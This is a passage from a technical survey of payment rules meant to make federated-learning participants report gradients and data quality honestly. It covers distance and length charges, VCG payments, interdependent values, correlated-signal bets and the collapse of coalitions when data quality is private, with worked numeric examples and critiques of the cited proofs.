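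Dorner and colleagues tested the rule on neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. They used FeMNIST, a collection of 817,851 handwritten characters from 3,597 writers, and a set of tweets labelled by sentiment. Every writer was a worker. In each of 10,650 rounds the server drew three workers at random, and a random third of all workers added noise to their gradients. A worker's reward was the final model's loss on test data, so workers gained when the model got worse.

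| | FeMNIST | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with honest workers | 86% | 68% |
| Rise in loss from noise | 0.042 (noise level 9) | 0.079 (noise level 5) |
| Largest $C$ for which they give honest payments | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| 90% of honest workers paid less than | 0.006 | 0.034 |

On FeMNIST, a $C$ of 0.00005 was enough to make noise of level 9 unprofitable. The constants for the two datasets are between about 170 and 6,700 times smaller than the 1/3 that the mean game requires for three workers. They aren't comparable with 1/3 because in training a charge on squared distances between gradients has to offset a change in the loss, and the server multiplies the gradients by a learning rate of 0.06 before they affect the model.

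The test was harder than the theory requires in one respect, because about 1,200 writers added noise together and all of them benefited from the resulting rise in loss. One writer acting alone would have raised the loss far less and paid at least as much. A smaller $C$ would therefore deter individuals, and honest workers would pay less.

Those payments matter more on Twitter, where one honest worker in ten paid 0.034 or more, over 40% of what the liars stood to gain. These figures are averages over ten runs, so payments in a single run would vary more. When Dorner and colleagues replaced the average with the coordinate-wise median, workers could still do as much damage as before by adding more noise. Charging them for their distance from the median again removed the gain from doing so.

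### The length of the report

Dorner and colleagues assume that all workers draw their data from the same source, so a distant report is probably a noisy one. That assumption fails for workers whose data really differ. Chakarov and colleagues built their charge for such workers, and it depends on the squared length of a report:

$$p_t^i = C_t\Big[\lVert m_t^i\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert m_t^j\rVert^2\Big].$$

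Under the length rule, a worker pays if its report is longer than the others' reports and receives money if it is shorter. Suppose three workers report $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$. All three reports have length 1, so nobody pays. Under the distance rule with $C=1$, the first and third workers would each pay the second 0.33, although the reports differ only in direction. The length rule also works with two workers, because a worker's report has no effect on the amount it receives from the other.

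The gain from a lie grows at most in proportion to its size, while the charge grows with its square. Let $d$ be the root mean square distance between a worker's report and its true gradient in one round. Chakarov and colleagues show that the lie changes the worker's final reward by at most $K_t d$ and raises its charge by at least $C_t d^2$. The profit is therefore at most $K_t d - C_t d^2$, so a lie can be profitable only if $d < K_t/C_t$. Setting $C_t = K_t/\varepsilon$ makes every lie larger than $\varepsilon$ unprofitable. By their Theorem 5.1, a worker's total gain from lying is at most $\varepsilon\sum_t K_t$ while the others are honest, which is the ε-Bayesian form of incentive compatibility. The theorem allows any reward that changes at a limited rate with the model, so it covers rivals as well as workers with unusual data.

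The constant $K_t$ is where the theory loses touch with practice. It equals $\sqrt{2\mathcal{C}_t}\,\gamma_t L/N$, where $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the limit on how fast the reward changes, and

$$\mathcal{C}_t = \prod_{l=t+1}^{T} 2\big(1-2\gamma_l c_{\min}+\gamma_l^2 c_{\max}^2\big)$$

limits how much a disturbance in round $t$ can grow by the end of training, with $c_{\max}$ the largest curvature. When the learning rate is small, each factor in the product is close to 2. With 100 rounds to go, $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}_t}$ is then about $10^{15}$. No learning rate brings a factor below 1 unless $c_{\max}$ is less than 1.41 times $c_{\min}$, and few real problems are that regular. The 2 comes from a loose inequality in the proof, so the charge that a server needs is probably far smaller. Chakarov and colleagues used a constant $C$ in their experiments.

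Their Theorem 5.2 limits what an approximately honest worker pays over the whole run. It uses two measures of heterogeneity: $\zeta^2$ limits how far the squared length of a worker's gradient can differ from that of the average gradient, and $\rho^2$ limits the difference between two workers' gradient variances. The printed bound omits a division by $\varepsilon$ that follows from the choice of $C_t$. With it restored, the total payment is at most

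$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sum_{t=1}^{T} K_t\Big[2\varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon\sigma + 2\varepsilon\lVert\nabla F_i(\theta_t)\rVert + 2\zeta^2+\rho^2\Big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of a worker's gradient. The heterogeneity terms do not shrink with $\varepsilon$, so dividing by $\varepsilon$ makes them grow without limit as the server insists on greater honesty. Chen and Wang acknowledge the same trade-off in their own rule and warn that higher payments may put workers off joining. In both $K_t$ and the bound, more workers mean smaller payments, since each worker has less influence on the model.

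Theorem 5.3 states that the excess loss falls as $1/T$ when everyone is approximately honest. Its proof uses a lemma that requires reports to equal the true average gradient in expectation, and a worker that keeps scaling its gradient violates that condition. In the four-worker example, if worker 1 multiplies its gradient by 1.1 in every round, training settles at 1.23 instead of 1.25. More rounds don't remove this error, though it is small when $\varepsilon$ is small.

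The length rule also cannot detect when a worker lies about its gradient's direction. Chakarov and colleagues allow scaling factors with $|a|\ge 1$, which include $-1$, but their proof needs $a \ge 1$. A worker that reverses the sign of its gradient pushes the model the wrong way and pays the same as an honest worker. A worker that wants a better model wouldn't reverse the sign, but a rival might.

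Smaller rotations can help even a worker that cares only about its own model. Suppose two workers both report $(0,1)$, and a third has the gradient $(1,0)$ and wants the average to be as close as possible to that gradient. If it reports honestly, the average is $(0.33, 0.67)$, at a squared distance of 0.89. If it sends $(0.83,-0.55)$, which also has length 1, the squared distance falls to 0.75 and the payment stays the same. Claim 5.8 extends the theorem to changes of direction, but it does not apply here because the report's component along the true gradient is only 0.83.

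Chakarov and colleagues tested the charge in their three-worker experiments, where one worker amplified its gradients. They trained an image network on FeMNIST for 10,650 rounds, and a sentiment classifier on tweets and a next-character predictor on Shakespeare for 3,550 rounds each. They averaged the results over ten runs. The worker's utility was the negative of its loss on its own test data, minus its payments. For large enough $C$, this utility fell as the worker's amplification factor rose, most clearly on FeMNIST and Shakespeare. Twitter was a weak test because amplification barely helped the worker there even without the charge. The rule also worked with the coordinate-wise median and with Federated Averaging. The plots show the utility of the misreporting worker, but not how much the two honest workers paid.

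### What an honest worker with unusual data pays

The table lists what each worker in the four-worker example pays per round under the length rule once training has settled, in multiples of $C$. Negative numbers are money received.

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | −1.3 | −9.3 | 17.3 | −6.7 |
| Worker 1 triples its gradient | 17.8 | −24.3 | 29.8 | −23.3 |
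| Worker 1 sends zero | −4.7 | −3.3 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| Worker 2 sends zero | 0.0 | −9.0 | 14.5 | −5.6 |

Worker 3 pays in every row although it never lies. Its loss is steep and its optimum is far from the consensus, so its gradient is still large when the model stops moving. When worker 1 triples its gradient, worker 3 pays more than worker 1 does, because the lie pushes the model further from worker 3's optimum and makes worker 3's honest gradient larger. The distance rule produces the same table because the average report is zero once training has settled, so a report's distance from the average equals its length.

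Worker 3's bill depends on how strongly the server must deter the others. Let $S$ be the sum of the coefficients $C$ over all rounds, and ignore the early rounds. To stop worker 1 from amplifying even slightly, $S$ must reach about 0.072. Worker 3 then pays 1.25 in total, on top of a loss of 3.69. The bill doesn't depend on the number of rounds, since a longer run needs a smaller $C$ per round.

Dorner and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix on ethics. Their theorem that the expected payment is zero assumes that no worker can tell in advance whether its data are unusual. A hospital that treats rare diseases can tell, and might not take part, even though its data may help the model most. They recommend keeping $C$ as low as possible and using such charges only among firms, not individuals.

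### Charges between neighbours

In the serverless setting of Chen and Wang, each worker keeps its own copy of the model. In every round worker $i$ takes a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models, then takes a step along its reported gradient:

$$\theta_{i,t+1} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\theta_{j,t} - \lambda_t m_{i,t}.$$

Neighbours never see one another's gradients, only the models. Any two neighbours $i$ and $j$ therefore compute, for each of them,

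$$\Delta_{i,t} = \lVert \theta_{i,t+1}-2\theta_{i,t}+\theta_{i,t-1}\rVert^2 ,$$

and the one with the larger value pays the other $C_t$ times the difference. Both hold all the numbers they need, so each can check the other's calculation.

The quantity $\Delta$ measures how much a worker's step differs from its previous step. If a parameter goes from 10 to 9 to 8.1, the latest step has length 0.9 but differs from the previous one by only 0.1, so $\Delta$ is 0.01. Steps change gradually in honest training, and Chen and Wang argue that a false report stands out more against these small changes than against the steps themselves.

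The method lowers the learning rate as $\lambda_t = \lambda_0/(t+1)^v$ and aims to reduce the permitted lie as $\delta/(t+1)^r$, where $v$ is between 1/2 and 2/3 and $r$ is between $1-v$ and $v$. Lemma 2 gives a coefficient $C_t$ that achieves this while the neighbours are honest. The most a worker can gain in round $t$ is then proportional to $\delta/(t+1)^{v+r}$. Because $v+r$ exceeds 1, these gains have a finite sum even over infinitely many rounds (Theorem 2). In the rules with a server, the corresponding bound grows without limit as training continues. By Theorem 1, every worker's model also converges to the true optimum, with a squared distance of order $1/T^v$ for strongly convex losses. This is slower than the $1/T$ of the rules with a server, but no permanent error remains because the lies shrink to zero.

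The finite sum can still be large. In the FeMNIST experiment, $v$ was 0.55 and $r$ was 0.51, so the total is about 17 times the first round's bound, and more than half of it comes after round 10,000.

The proof has a more serious gap. $\Delta$ measures changes in behavior, so a worker can keep lying without raising it. Suppose a worker's honest step is 0.1 in every round. If it reports triple its honest gradient, its step rises to 0.3 and $\Delta$ is 0.04. If it does the same in the next round, the two steps are equal and $\Delta$ is zero again. Returning to honesty would then cost the worker as much as starting to lie did. The gap arises because the proof of Lemma 2 assumes honest earlier rounds when it estimates an honest worker's $\Delta$.

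Random batches make a worker's steps fluctuate. A worker that triples its gradient also triples these fluctuations, so it pays more in every round, which may be why the rule worked in experiments. Honest workers also pay more than the theory suggests, because the proof treats a worker's gradient as a smooth function of the model and leaves out the noise that each new batch adds.

Chen and Wang tested five workers in a ring, with FeMNIST and about four million Shakespeare sequences divided unevenly among them. Two of the workers could scale their gradients or add noise. Without payments, both kinds of lie raised the liars' utility on both datasets. With a large enough $C$, honesty was best for them, and the payments also reduced the damage to the model's accuracy. These runs used a milder coefficient than the theorem's. It grew as $t^{0.08}$, while the lemma's $C_t$ contains a factor that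 grows as $t^{1.06}$ at these settings.

### Reports that are too short

None of these experiments included a report shorter than the true gradient, and the theorems of Chakarov and colleagues and of Chen and Wang don't cover such reports. But under the length rule, a worker is always charged less for a shorter report, and a worker that sends zero receives $C_t$ times the average squared length of the others' reports.

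A worker that sends zero also loses its influence on the model, so whether it gains overall depends on $C_t$. In a single round, ignoring the effect on later payments, a worker with gradient $g$ saves $C_t\lVert g\rVert^2$ by sending zero instead of reporting honestly. The lie has size $\lVert g\rVert$, so it lowers the worker's reward by at most $K_t\lVert g\rVert$. With the theorem's choice of $C_t = K_t/\varepsilon$, the saving is $K_t\lVert g\rVert^2/\varepsilon$, which exceeds the loss whenever $\lVert g\rVert > \varepsilon$. The server wants $\varepsilon$ to be much smaller than the gradient, since otherwise the theorem would permit lies as large as the gradient itself. The charge that guarantees honesty among workers who can only amplify therefore makes sending zero more profitable than honesty for everyone else.

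A milder charge doesn't have this effect, but it still gives workers a reason to shrink their reports. If a worker multiplies its gradient by $a$, its charge is $C a^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, which falls as $a$ drops below 1. When $C$ is just large enough to remove the gain from raising $a$ slightly above 1, the incentives to raise and lower $a$ balance at 1. With any larger $C$, the worker gains by going below 1. In the four-worker example, the balance is at $S = 0.072$ for worker 1 and $S = 0.094$ for worker 3, so no single charge makes both honest. At $S = 0.1$, worker 1 does best by multiplying its gradient by about 0.77. Requiring $a$ to be at least 1 hides this problem, because a worker that would do better below 1 stays at 1.

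Sending zero is a larger change, and at these charges it would leave worker 1 worse off. At $S = 0.072$, worker 1 would collect an extra 0.24 but its loss would rise by 0.69. Worker 2's loss barely rises when it sends zero, and it receives $9.3C$ per round if it works and $9.0C$ if it doesn't. Altogether, idling leaves it worse off by about 0.05. If computing a gradient in every round costs more than that over the run, worker 2 does better to stop working and keep collecting payments. Refusing to pay for reports of zero wouldn't help, since worker 2 could send a tiny random vector instead.

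Chen and Wang argue that free-riding is unprofitable under their rule. A worker's $\Delta$ depends partly on how far its model is from its neighbours' models, so using a zero gradient does not guarantee a smaller $\Delta$ than theirs. Free-riding also gives the worker a worse model, since its own data no longer influence training. The first reason shows that the payment is uncertain, but a worker that maximises its expected payoff cares about the average. The second is right about the direction of the effect but does not establish its size, which is tiny for a worker like worker 2. It also ignores the cost of computing, which free-riding avoids.

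Chen and Wang concede in Remark 3 that malicious workers, who don't care about their own payoff, could collect money from their neighbours by always using very small gradients, and they leave such workers to future work. But if small gradients bring in money, selfish workers can collect it too, and they will use small gradients whenever the money and the saved effort outweigh the loss in model quality.

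### Guessing what the others will report

The distance rule rewards reports for being close to the average, not for being short. A worker often has a better guess at the average than its own data alone provide.

Suppose the mean that the workers are estimating is normally distributed around 0 with variance $v$, and each worker's sample equals the mean plus normal noise that also has variance $v$. Because the two variances are equal, a worker that sees 4 attributes half of it to the mean and half to noise, so its best estimate of the mean is 2. It also expects the other workers' honest reports to average 2, and should therefore report 2 to minimize its expected payment under the distance rule.

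A rival has a reason not to, because a report closer to the truth helps the others. When the others are honest and trust the average, the worker's expected payoff from a report $m$ is a constant plus

$$\frac{1 - C\big((N-1)^2-1\big)}{N^2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(m-\mu)^2\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the true mean. The 1 is the gain from misleading the others and the rest is the net charge. If $C$ is below the threshold, the worker wants its report to be as far from $\mu$ as possible. If $C$ is above it, the worker wants to be as close as possible, so it reports 2. With ten workers and a $C$ of 0.025, twice the threshold, reporting 2 instead of 4 saves 0.08 in charges and costs 0.04 in reward. Honesty is never the best report in this example, except that at the exact threshold the worker doesn't care what it sends.

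The theorem of Dorner and colleagues avoids this conclusion through their condition (4). They write a report as the worker's sample mean $\bar x_i$ plus noise plus a shift $b_i$, and require

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle \bar x_i-\mu,\; b_i\rangle = 0 ,$$

so the shift must be uncorrelated with the error in the worker's own data. Halving the report means a shift of $-\bar x_i/2$. That shift is most negative when the sample happens to be too high, and its correlation term is $-v/2$, so the condition forbids it. Under the condition, any shift adds to the expected squared distance between the report and the truth, which makes the honest report the closest one available.

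Dorner and colleagues introduce the condition to exclude strategies such as reporting $\mu$, which would depend on a lucky guess. They also assume that workers don't know the distributions from which their data come. In repeated training, though, a worker doesn't need a lucky guess, because the difference between two successive models, divided by the learning rate, is the average report of the last round. Every worker can calculate this average with little computation, and it is often a good forecast of the next one. A worker that blends its gradient with this forecast pays less than an honest one, and a worker that copies the forecast also avoids computing a gradient. Theorem 6.1 doesn't cover either strategy, since it only lets workers add noise.

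If only one worker hedges in the mean example, it does no harm, because 2 is a better estimate than 4. If all of them hedge, the average of many reports approaches half the true mean, and the incentive to hedge gets stronger. A worker that sees 4 and knows that the others halve their reports expects them to average 1, so its cheapest report is now 1. If workers care mainly about payments, they all end up reporting 0 whatever their data, so nobody pays anything and the server gets no information from the reports.

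## Charging each worker for its effect on the others: VCG payments

If a worker is charged for its report's distance or length, it can lower its bill by shrinking the report or moving it towards the expected average. A VCG payment instead charges the worker for the loss its report causes everyone else. The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the idea between 1961 and 1973. The Clarke-Groves mechanism for deciding whether to build a bridge is one version of it.

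### The payment and the proof

Suppose each worker sends the server its whole loss function $\hat F_i$, which may differ from its true loss $F_i$. The server picks the model $\hat\theta$ that minimises the sum of the reported losses and charges worker $i$

$$p_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\hat F_j(\hat\theta) \;-\; \min_\theta \sum_{j\neq i}\hat F_j(\theta).$$

The first term is the others' total loss under the chosen model. The second is the lowest total they could have had without worker $i$. Honesty is a dominant strategy for three reasons.

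1. Worker $i$'s total cost, its loss plus its payment, is $F_i(\hat\theta)+\sum_{j\neq i}\hat F_j(\hat\theta)$ minus the second term.
2. The second term doesn't contain worker $i$'s report, so the report matters only through $\hat\theta$.
3. If the worker reports $F_i$, the server chooses $\hat\theta$ to minimise exactly the sum in step 1, so no other report can make the worker's cost lower.

The argument holds whatever the other workers report. In the example with four workers and one parameter, its value would be 1.5 without worker 1, and the other three workers' total loss would be 8.

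| Worker 1's behavior | Model | Its loss | Others' total loss | Payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.25 | 1.5625 | 8.3125 | 0.3125 | 1.875 |
| Triples its gradient | 0.9375 | 0.879 | 9.582 | 1.582 | 2.461 |
| Sends zero | 1.5 | 2.25 | 8 | 0 | 2.25 |

For any model $x$, worker 1's total cost is $1.875 + 6(x-1.25)^2$. Moving the model away from 1.25 in either direction raises this cost, so worker 1 gains nothing by shrinking or inflating its report. The length rule lacks this property. Worker 2 still has little reason not to idle, since sending zero raises its total cost by only 0.015.

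When all four workers are honest, they pay 0.3125, 0.0125, 1.6875 and 0.1125, and the server collects 2.125. Worker 3 again pays by far the most, because its steep loss moves the model a long way. Its loss and payment add up to 5.375, which is less than the loss of 8.75 it would have under the model the others would choose without it, but more than the loss of 2 it would have if it trained alone.

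Rearranging the formula shows that worker $i$ does better by joining only if the total loss of all workers under the shared model is lower than it would be if worker $i$ trained alone and the others trained together. In the example, no worker meets this condition because each knows its own loss exactly and gains nothing from the others' data. Real workers have noisy data, so they can benefit from joining.

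### What training does not supply

VCG needs every worker's whole loss function. A gradient gives only the slope at one point, and sending enough information to rebuild the loss elsewhere would expose the data that federated learning is meant to protect. A different payment formula is unlikely to avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem of Kevin Roberts that, under mild conditions, variants of VCG are the only incentive-compatible mechanisms. The median rules are an exception only because they assume single-peaked preferences.

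The proof also needs an exact optimum. If the server's search stops within $\eta$ of the lowest total loss, a worker may gain up to $\eta$ by a lie that steers the search to a better point. For neural networks, $\eta$ is usually unknown. Finding the exact optimum can be intractable even for simpler problems. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, consider how many examples each worker should collect so that all of them reach a target accuracy at the lowest total cost. They prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard, so they use an approximation whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum and reimburse each worker for the examples it collects. The reimbursement, which someone must fund, makes it optimal for workers to report their data distributions honestly.

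If the server estimates losses from reports instead of receiving them directly, the guarantee weakens similarly. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) proves that honesty is then optimal only up to the error in the learned costs.

With $N$ workers, the server must also solve $N+1$ optimisation problems, one for the model and one for each payment. It also can't safely return the money it collects. If it shared out the 2.125 equally, each worker would receive a quarter of the others' payments and would have a reason to misreport to raise them. Chen and Wang give this surplus and the need for a central server as reasons for not using VCG.

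### Computing the payment from gradients

*Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (Zhang et al., 2021) presents a two-phase algorithm that estimates VCG payments without asking any worker for its loss function. The algorithm uses the fact that the change in a loss between two models equals the integral of its gradient along the path between them.

1. The workers train the shared model $w^*$ in the usual way.
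2. For each worker $k$, the server starts again from $w^*$ and continues training with everyone except $k$. In every step, it adds to $k$'s bill the distance moved times the slope of the others' loss.

With step size $\eta$ and weight $p_j$ for worker $j$, each step adds

$$\frac{\eta}{p_k}\Big\lVert \sum_{j\neq k}p_j\nabla F_j(w)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

The paper prints this update with the opposite sign, which would make the server pay the workers.

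In the four-worker example, the others' gradient at 1.25 is −2.5, and removing worker 1 moves the model to 1.5. With very small steps, the computed payment approaches the exact value of 0.3125. It is 0.329 if each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap and 0.417 if each closes half. By Proposition 5, the error for $N$ workers with equal weights and $T_2$ steps is at most $(N-1)\,c_{\max}L_f^2\,(T_2+1)\,\eta^2$, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the loss and $L_f$ the largest gradient.

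The second phase looks expensive, but an honest worker's payment shrinks as the federation grows. Removing one of $N$ equally weighted workers moves the optimum by at most $L_f/(c_{\min}N)$, where $c_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature, and the resulting payment is at most

$$\frac{c_{\max}L_f^2}{2c_{\min}^2N}.$$

Once this falls below the permitted error $\epsilon$, the server can charge honest workers nothing and skip the second phase. A worker that cheats is still charged. If worker $k$ has pulled the model towards its own optimum, the other workers' gradient at the current model is large, so the algorithm keeps iterating and worker $k$'s charge grows.

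The number of training rounds grows as $\log N$, while according to Theorem 1 the number of rounds in the second phase doesn't grow with $N$. That is right for very large federations, where the second phase needs no rounds, but it looks optimistic for medium-sized ones. The theorem sets the step size to $1/(Nc_{\max})$, so each step closes only about a fraction $c_{\min}/(Nc_{\max})$ of the gap, but the theorem's step count is based on each step closing a fraction $c_{\min}/c_{\max}$.

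The resulting guarantee is weaker than a dominant strategy. If the others follow the protocol, then with probability $1-\delta$ a worker gains at most $2\epsilon$ plus a statistical error by deviating. With equal weights, the main part of that error is

$$\frac{L_\ell^2\,d\,\log(2d/\delta)}{2c_{\min}}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_k\frac{1}{n_k},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $n_k$ the number of worker $k$'s examples and $L_\ell$ the largest gradient on a single example. The error arises because a worker wants low loss on new data, while the payment uses loss on the training data. It falls when each worker has more examples, but not when more workers join, and it is too large to be useful when $d$ is much larger than $n_k$. Heterogeneity doesn't appear in it, unlike in the bound on payments under the length rule.

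A second version adds differential privacy, which uses random noise to hide the influence of any single example. Noisy gradients remove the saving from large $N$, so the server splits the workers into random groups and runs one extra optimisation per group, with that group left out. The number of groups needs to grow only as $\sqrt{N/\epsilon}$. Grouping doesn't weaken the incentive, since a worker's report still has no effect on the second term of its payment, but it does change the amounts. If workers 1 and 2 formed one group in the four-worker example, worker 1 would pay 0.23 instead of 0.31, and worker 2 would receive 0.52 instead of paying 0.01.

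### Gaps in the gradient version

In the second phase, a worker computes gradients that determine only other workers' bills. The model is already final and the worker's own bill doesn't depend on what it sends, so it has no incentive to be honest. If computing costs anything, it is better off sending zeros. If everyone sends zeros, every bill is zero and nothing deters cheating in the first phase. A rival might also send false gradients to raise a competitor's bill. Zhang and colleagues assume that computing and communication cost nothing and leave those costs to future work.

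The payment also can't reward useful data. The others' training loss is always lowest when the model is fit without worker $k$, so the charge is never negative. A hospital whose records help everybody predict new cases still pays, because its data pull the model away from the best fit to the others' existing records.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with ten workers who trained a logistic regression on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Each worker was assigned one digit. An image went to the worker assigned its digit with probability $\Delta$, and otherwise to a random worker. Honest training with the payments gave a much lower loss than Federated Averaging with one worker that amplified its gradients. But no worker cheated in the runs with payments, so the test measured the damage from cheating but not whether the payments prevent it.

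Once $\Delta$ exceeded 0.15, workers did better by training alone than by joining and paying. A $\Delta$ of 0.15 is mild heterogeneity, with about 24% of a worker's images showing its own digit, compared with 10% if the images were spread evenly.

### When workers learn from one another's data

The proof assumes that each worker knows its own loss function. But in learning, a worker wants a model that does well on new data, and it can get information about which model that is from the other workers' data. Economists call such values interdependent. The server can treat the reports in two ways, and VCG fails under both.

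Suppose first that the server treats each report as what the worker wants, so it takes the loss of a worker that reports $m$ to be $(\theta-m)^2$. In the earlier example of a shared mean, a worker that sees 4 expects the truth to be near 2. Its expected total cost is a constant plus $(m-2)^2/N$, so it reports 2 whatever the others do. This hedging still biases the model, but it doesn't grow in response to other workers' hedging as it does under the distance rule.

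Alternatively, the server can treat the reports as evidence about a shared truth $\mu$. Suppose four workers want the model to equal $\mu+3$, $\mu-1$, $\mu-1$ and $\mu-1$, and the server knows these offsets. Each worker reports a sample of $\mu$, and the server sets the model to the average sample, which is the best compromise because the offsets sum to zero. Ignoring noise, worker 1 has a squared-error loss of 9 and each of the others has a loss of 1. Without worker 1, the server would set the model to $\mu-1$ and the other three would have no loss, so worker 1 pays 3.

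Now worker 1 adds 12 to its sample. This raises the server's estimate of $\mu$ and the model by 3, which puts the model where worker 1 wants it. The others' true losses rise from 1 to 16 each. But the server calculates their losses from its estimate of $\mu$, which has moved as much as the model, so it still gets a loss of 1 for each and still charges 3. Step 2 of the proof fails because worker 1's report also changes the server's estimate of what the others want.

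Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that no choice of payments solves this problem in general. Suppose a hospital privately learns two numbers, $s_A$ and $s_B$, about two candidate models. Model A is worth $s_A$ to the hospital and $2s_A$ to everybody else. Model B is worth $s_B$ to the hospital and nothing to the others. The models have equal total value when $s_B = 3s_A$, for example at $(1,3)$ and $(2,6)$. For the hospital to choose correctly, it must be indifferent at these same points, which takes an extra payment of 2 for choosing A at $(1,3)$ and 4 at $(2,6)$. The server can't see the numbers, so it can attach only one payment to each model and can't satisfy both cases.

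Jehiel and Moldovanu's general condition is that a worker's information must affect its own values for any two outcomes in the same ratio as it affects the total values. In the example, the ratios are 1 to 1 and 3 to 1. The condition holds if the information matters only to the worker itself or matters equally to everybody, and otherwise only by coincidence. The result holds even with unlimited outside money.

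The requirement is much easier to meet when a worker's private information is a single number. In that case, ranking the outcomes by how strongly the number affects the worker must give the same order as ranking them by how strongly it affects the total. A gradient has one component per model parameter, so this exception helps little in training. However, the theorem assumes that the workers' signals are independent, and workers who estimate the same truth have correlated signals.

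### Charging after the results are known

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, restored efficiency by delaying payments until after the server has chosen the outcome and the workers have seen their losses from it. Each worker's payment then depends on the losses that the others actually experience. In the example with the offsets, if worker 1 lied, the others would report losses of 16 each, and worker 1's payment would rise from 3 to 48. Its total cost would be 48, compared with 12 if it were honest.

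The late reports have the same weakness as the second phase of the gradient algorithm, because a worker's report of its own loss changes only what others pay. Participation is also a problem. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, give a buyer-seller example in which a generalised form of this mechanism is efficient and incentive compatible but never guarantees that both want to trade.

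A milder fix may be enough when each worker knows little that the others don't. McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems*, call such agents informationally small and build on their earlier result that small changes to VCG then restore honest reporting. In their two-stage design, which *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms* also describes, the server first collects and publishes the information that matters to everyone. Each worker then knows how much it values each outcome, so the server can run ordinary VCG. A phone among thousands with similar data would be informationally small, but the only hospital that treats a rare disease would not.

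### Betting on the other workers' reports

Another solution is available when bidders' signals are correlated, because the seller can then use what each bidder knows about the others. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988), the seller attaches to each possible report a bet on what the other bidders will report. The seller chooses the bets so that, on average, a bidder breaks even by telling the truth and loses money by lying.

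Suppose each of two workers sees "high" or "low", and their signals agree 80% of the time. A worker that reports "high" wins 1 if the other also reports "high" and loses 4 otherwise. If it saw "high", this bet is worth $0.8\cdot1-0.2\cdot4=0$ on average. If it saw "low" but reports "high", the bet is worth $0.2\cdot1-0.8\cdot4=-3$. The server can multiply the stakes until a worker would lose more by lying than it could gain, and honest workers still break even. With suitable bets, the payments can also sum to zero. *Optimal Procurement Auction for Cooperative Production of Virtual Products* (2020) states a theorem that a mechanism of this kind can balance the budget and give everyone a reason to join, under two conditions on how the signals are correlated.

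One of these conditions is that no worker type's beliefs about the other workers are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. If a type's beliefs were such an average, the server could not design a bet that was fair for that type and bad for all the rest. The stakes also grow quickly as the correlation weakens. If the two signals agree only 51% of the time, deterring the same gain of 3 takes a bet in which the worker wins 73.5 or loses 76.5. A worker can't lose more than its deposit, so the scheme becomes impossible when the correlation is too weak.

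Economists have long doubted that anyone could run such a scheme. According to *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014), critics blame the assumptions that participants are risk-neutral and that they and the auctioneer all know the exact distribution of signals. The paper shows that an auctioneer can learn enough from a modest number of samples if the distribution is one of finitely many, but leaves the infinite case open. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) adds collusion and limited budgets to the reasons for failure, and proves that the method fails if the designer is too uncertain about what the participants believe. Peer prediction, which the next section covers, also pays for correlation but doesn't aim to choose the best outcome for everyone.

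### Private data quality and collapsing coalitions

Workers may also lie about how good their data are. Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, study workers that all want a model for the same target population but draw their examples from slightly wrong populations. Worker $j$'s bias $b_j$ is the largest gap, over all models in the class, between a model's error on the worker's population and its error on the target. A worker that collects $n$ examples on its own can guarantee an excess error of at most

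$$2\big[\alpha(1+n)^{-\gamma}+\beta+b_j\big],$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the learning problem. For a coalition, $n$ becomes the total number of examples and $b_j$ the average bias, weighted by examples. Each worker loses $a$ per unit of error and $c$ per example.

If the server knew every bias, the best plan would admit everybody but collect examples only from the workers with the best data. In the simplified plan that Capitaine and colleagues analyse, 100 workers with $\gamma=1/2$ would together supply about 21.5 times as many examples as one worker would collect alone. The server asks each contributor for the most examples it will give without preferring to leave.

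If the biases are private and the server just asks workers for them, the coalition collapses. A worker that claims better data could do better alone, so the server can ask less of it. Every contributor therefore claims the lowest possible bias. Suppose two contributors have biases of 0.01 and 0.05 and both claim 0.01. The server asks them for the same number of examples, so their true average bias is 0.03 and the guaranteed error is 0.04 worse than planned. The better worker was only just willing to join, so it leaves. In general, a contributor stays only if it has exaggerated at least as much as the average contributor. They can all stay only if they exaggerate equally, which is impossible when they have different biases and claim the same one. In every pure-strategy equilibrium, the coalition is either empty or consists only of the worker with the worst data. Capitaine and colleagues compare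 this with George Akerlof's used-car market, where sellers of good cars withdraw because buyers can't tell which cars are good.

When money can change hands, Capitaine and colleagues propose VCG payments, which tie each worker's payoff to the total welfare. But their formula uses the workers' actual payoffs, which depend on the true biases, so values are interdependent here too. If the server instead calculated the payments from the claimed biases, a worker could gain by understating its bias. With ten workers, one that supplies a tenth of the examples and claims a bias of 0.01 instead of 0.05 would lower the calculated error of the other nine by 0.008 each. Its payment would improve by $0.072a$, even if the claim changed nobody's number of examples. To avoid this, the server has to wait for the real results, as in Mezzetti's mechanism. Some workers must also receive money, since good data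 benefit the others.

Capitaine and colleagues also offer a scheme without money, in which workers don't state their quality. The server takes a small sample from each worker and compares it with a reference sample from the target population. For a yes-or-no classification task, it flips the labels in the worker's sample, merges the result with the reference sample and trains a classifier on both. If the worker's data match the target, no classifier can fit the original and the flipped labels at once, so a more accurate classifier indicates a larger bias in the worker's data. The server then decides how many examples to request, with a margin in the worker's favour so that estimation errors don't drive good workers away.

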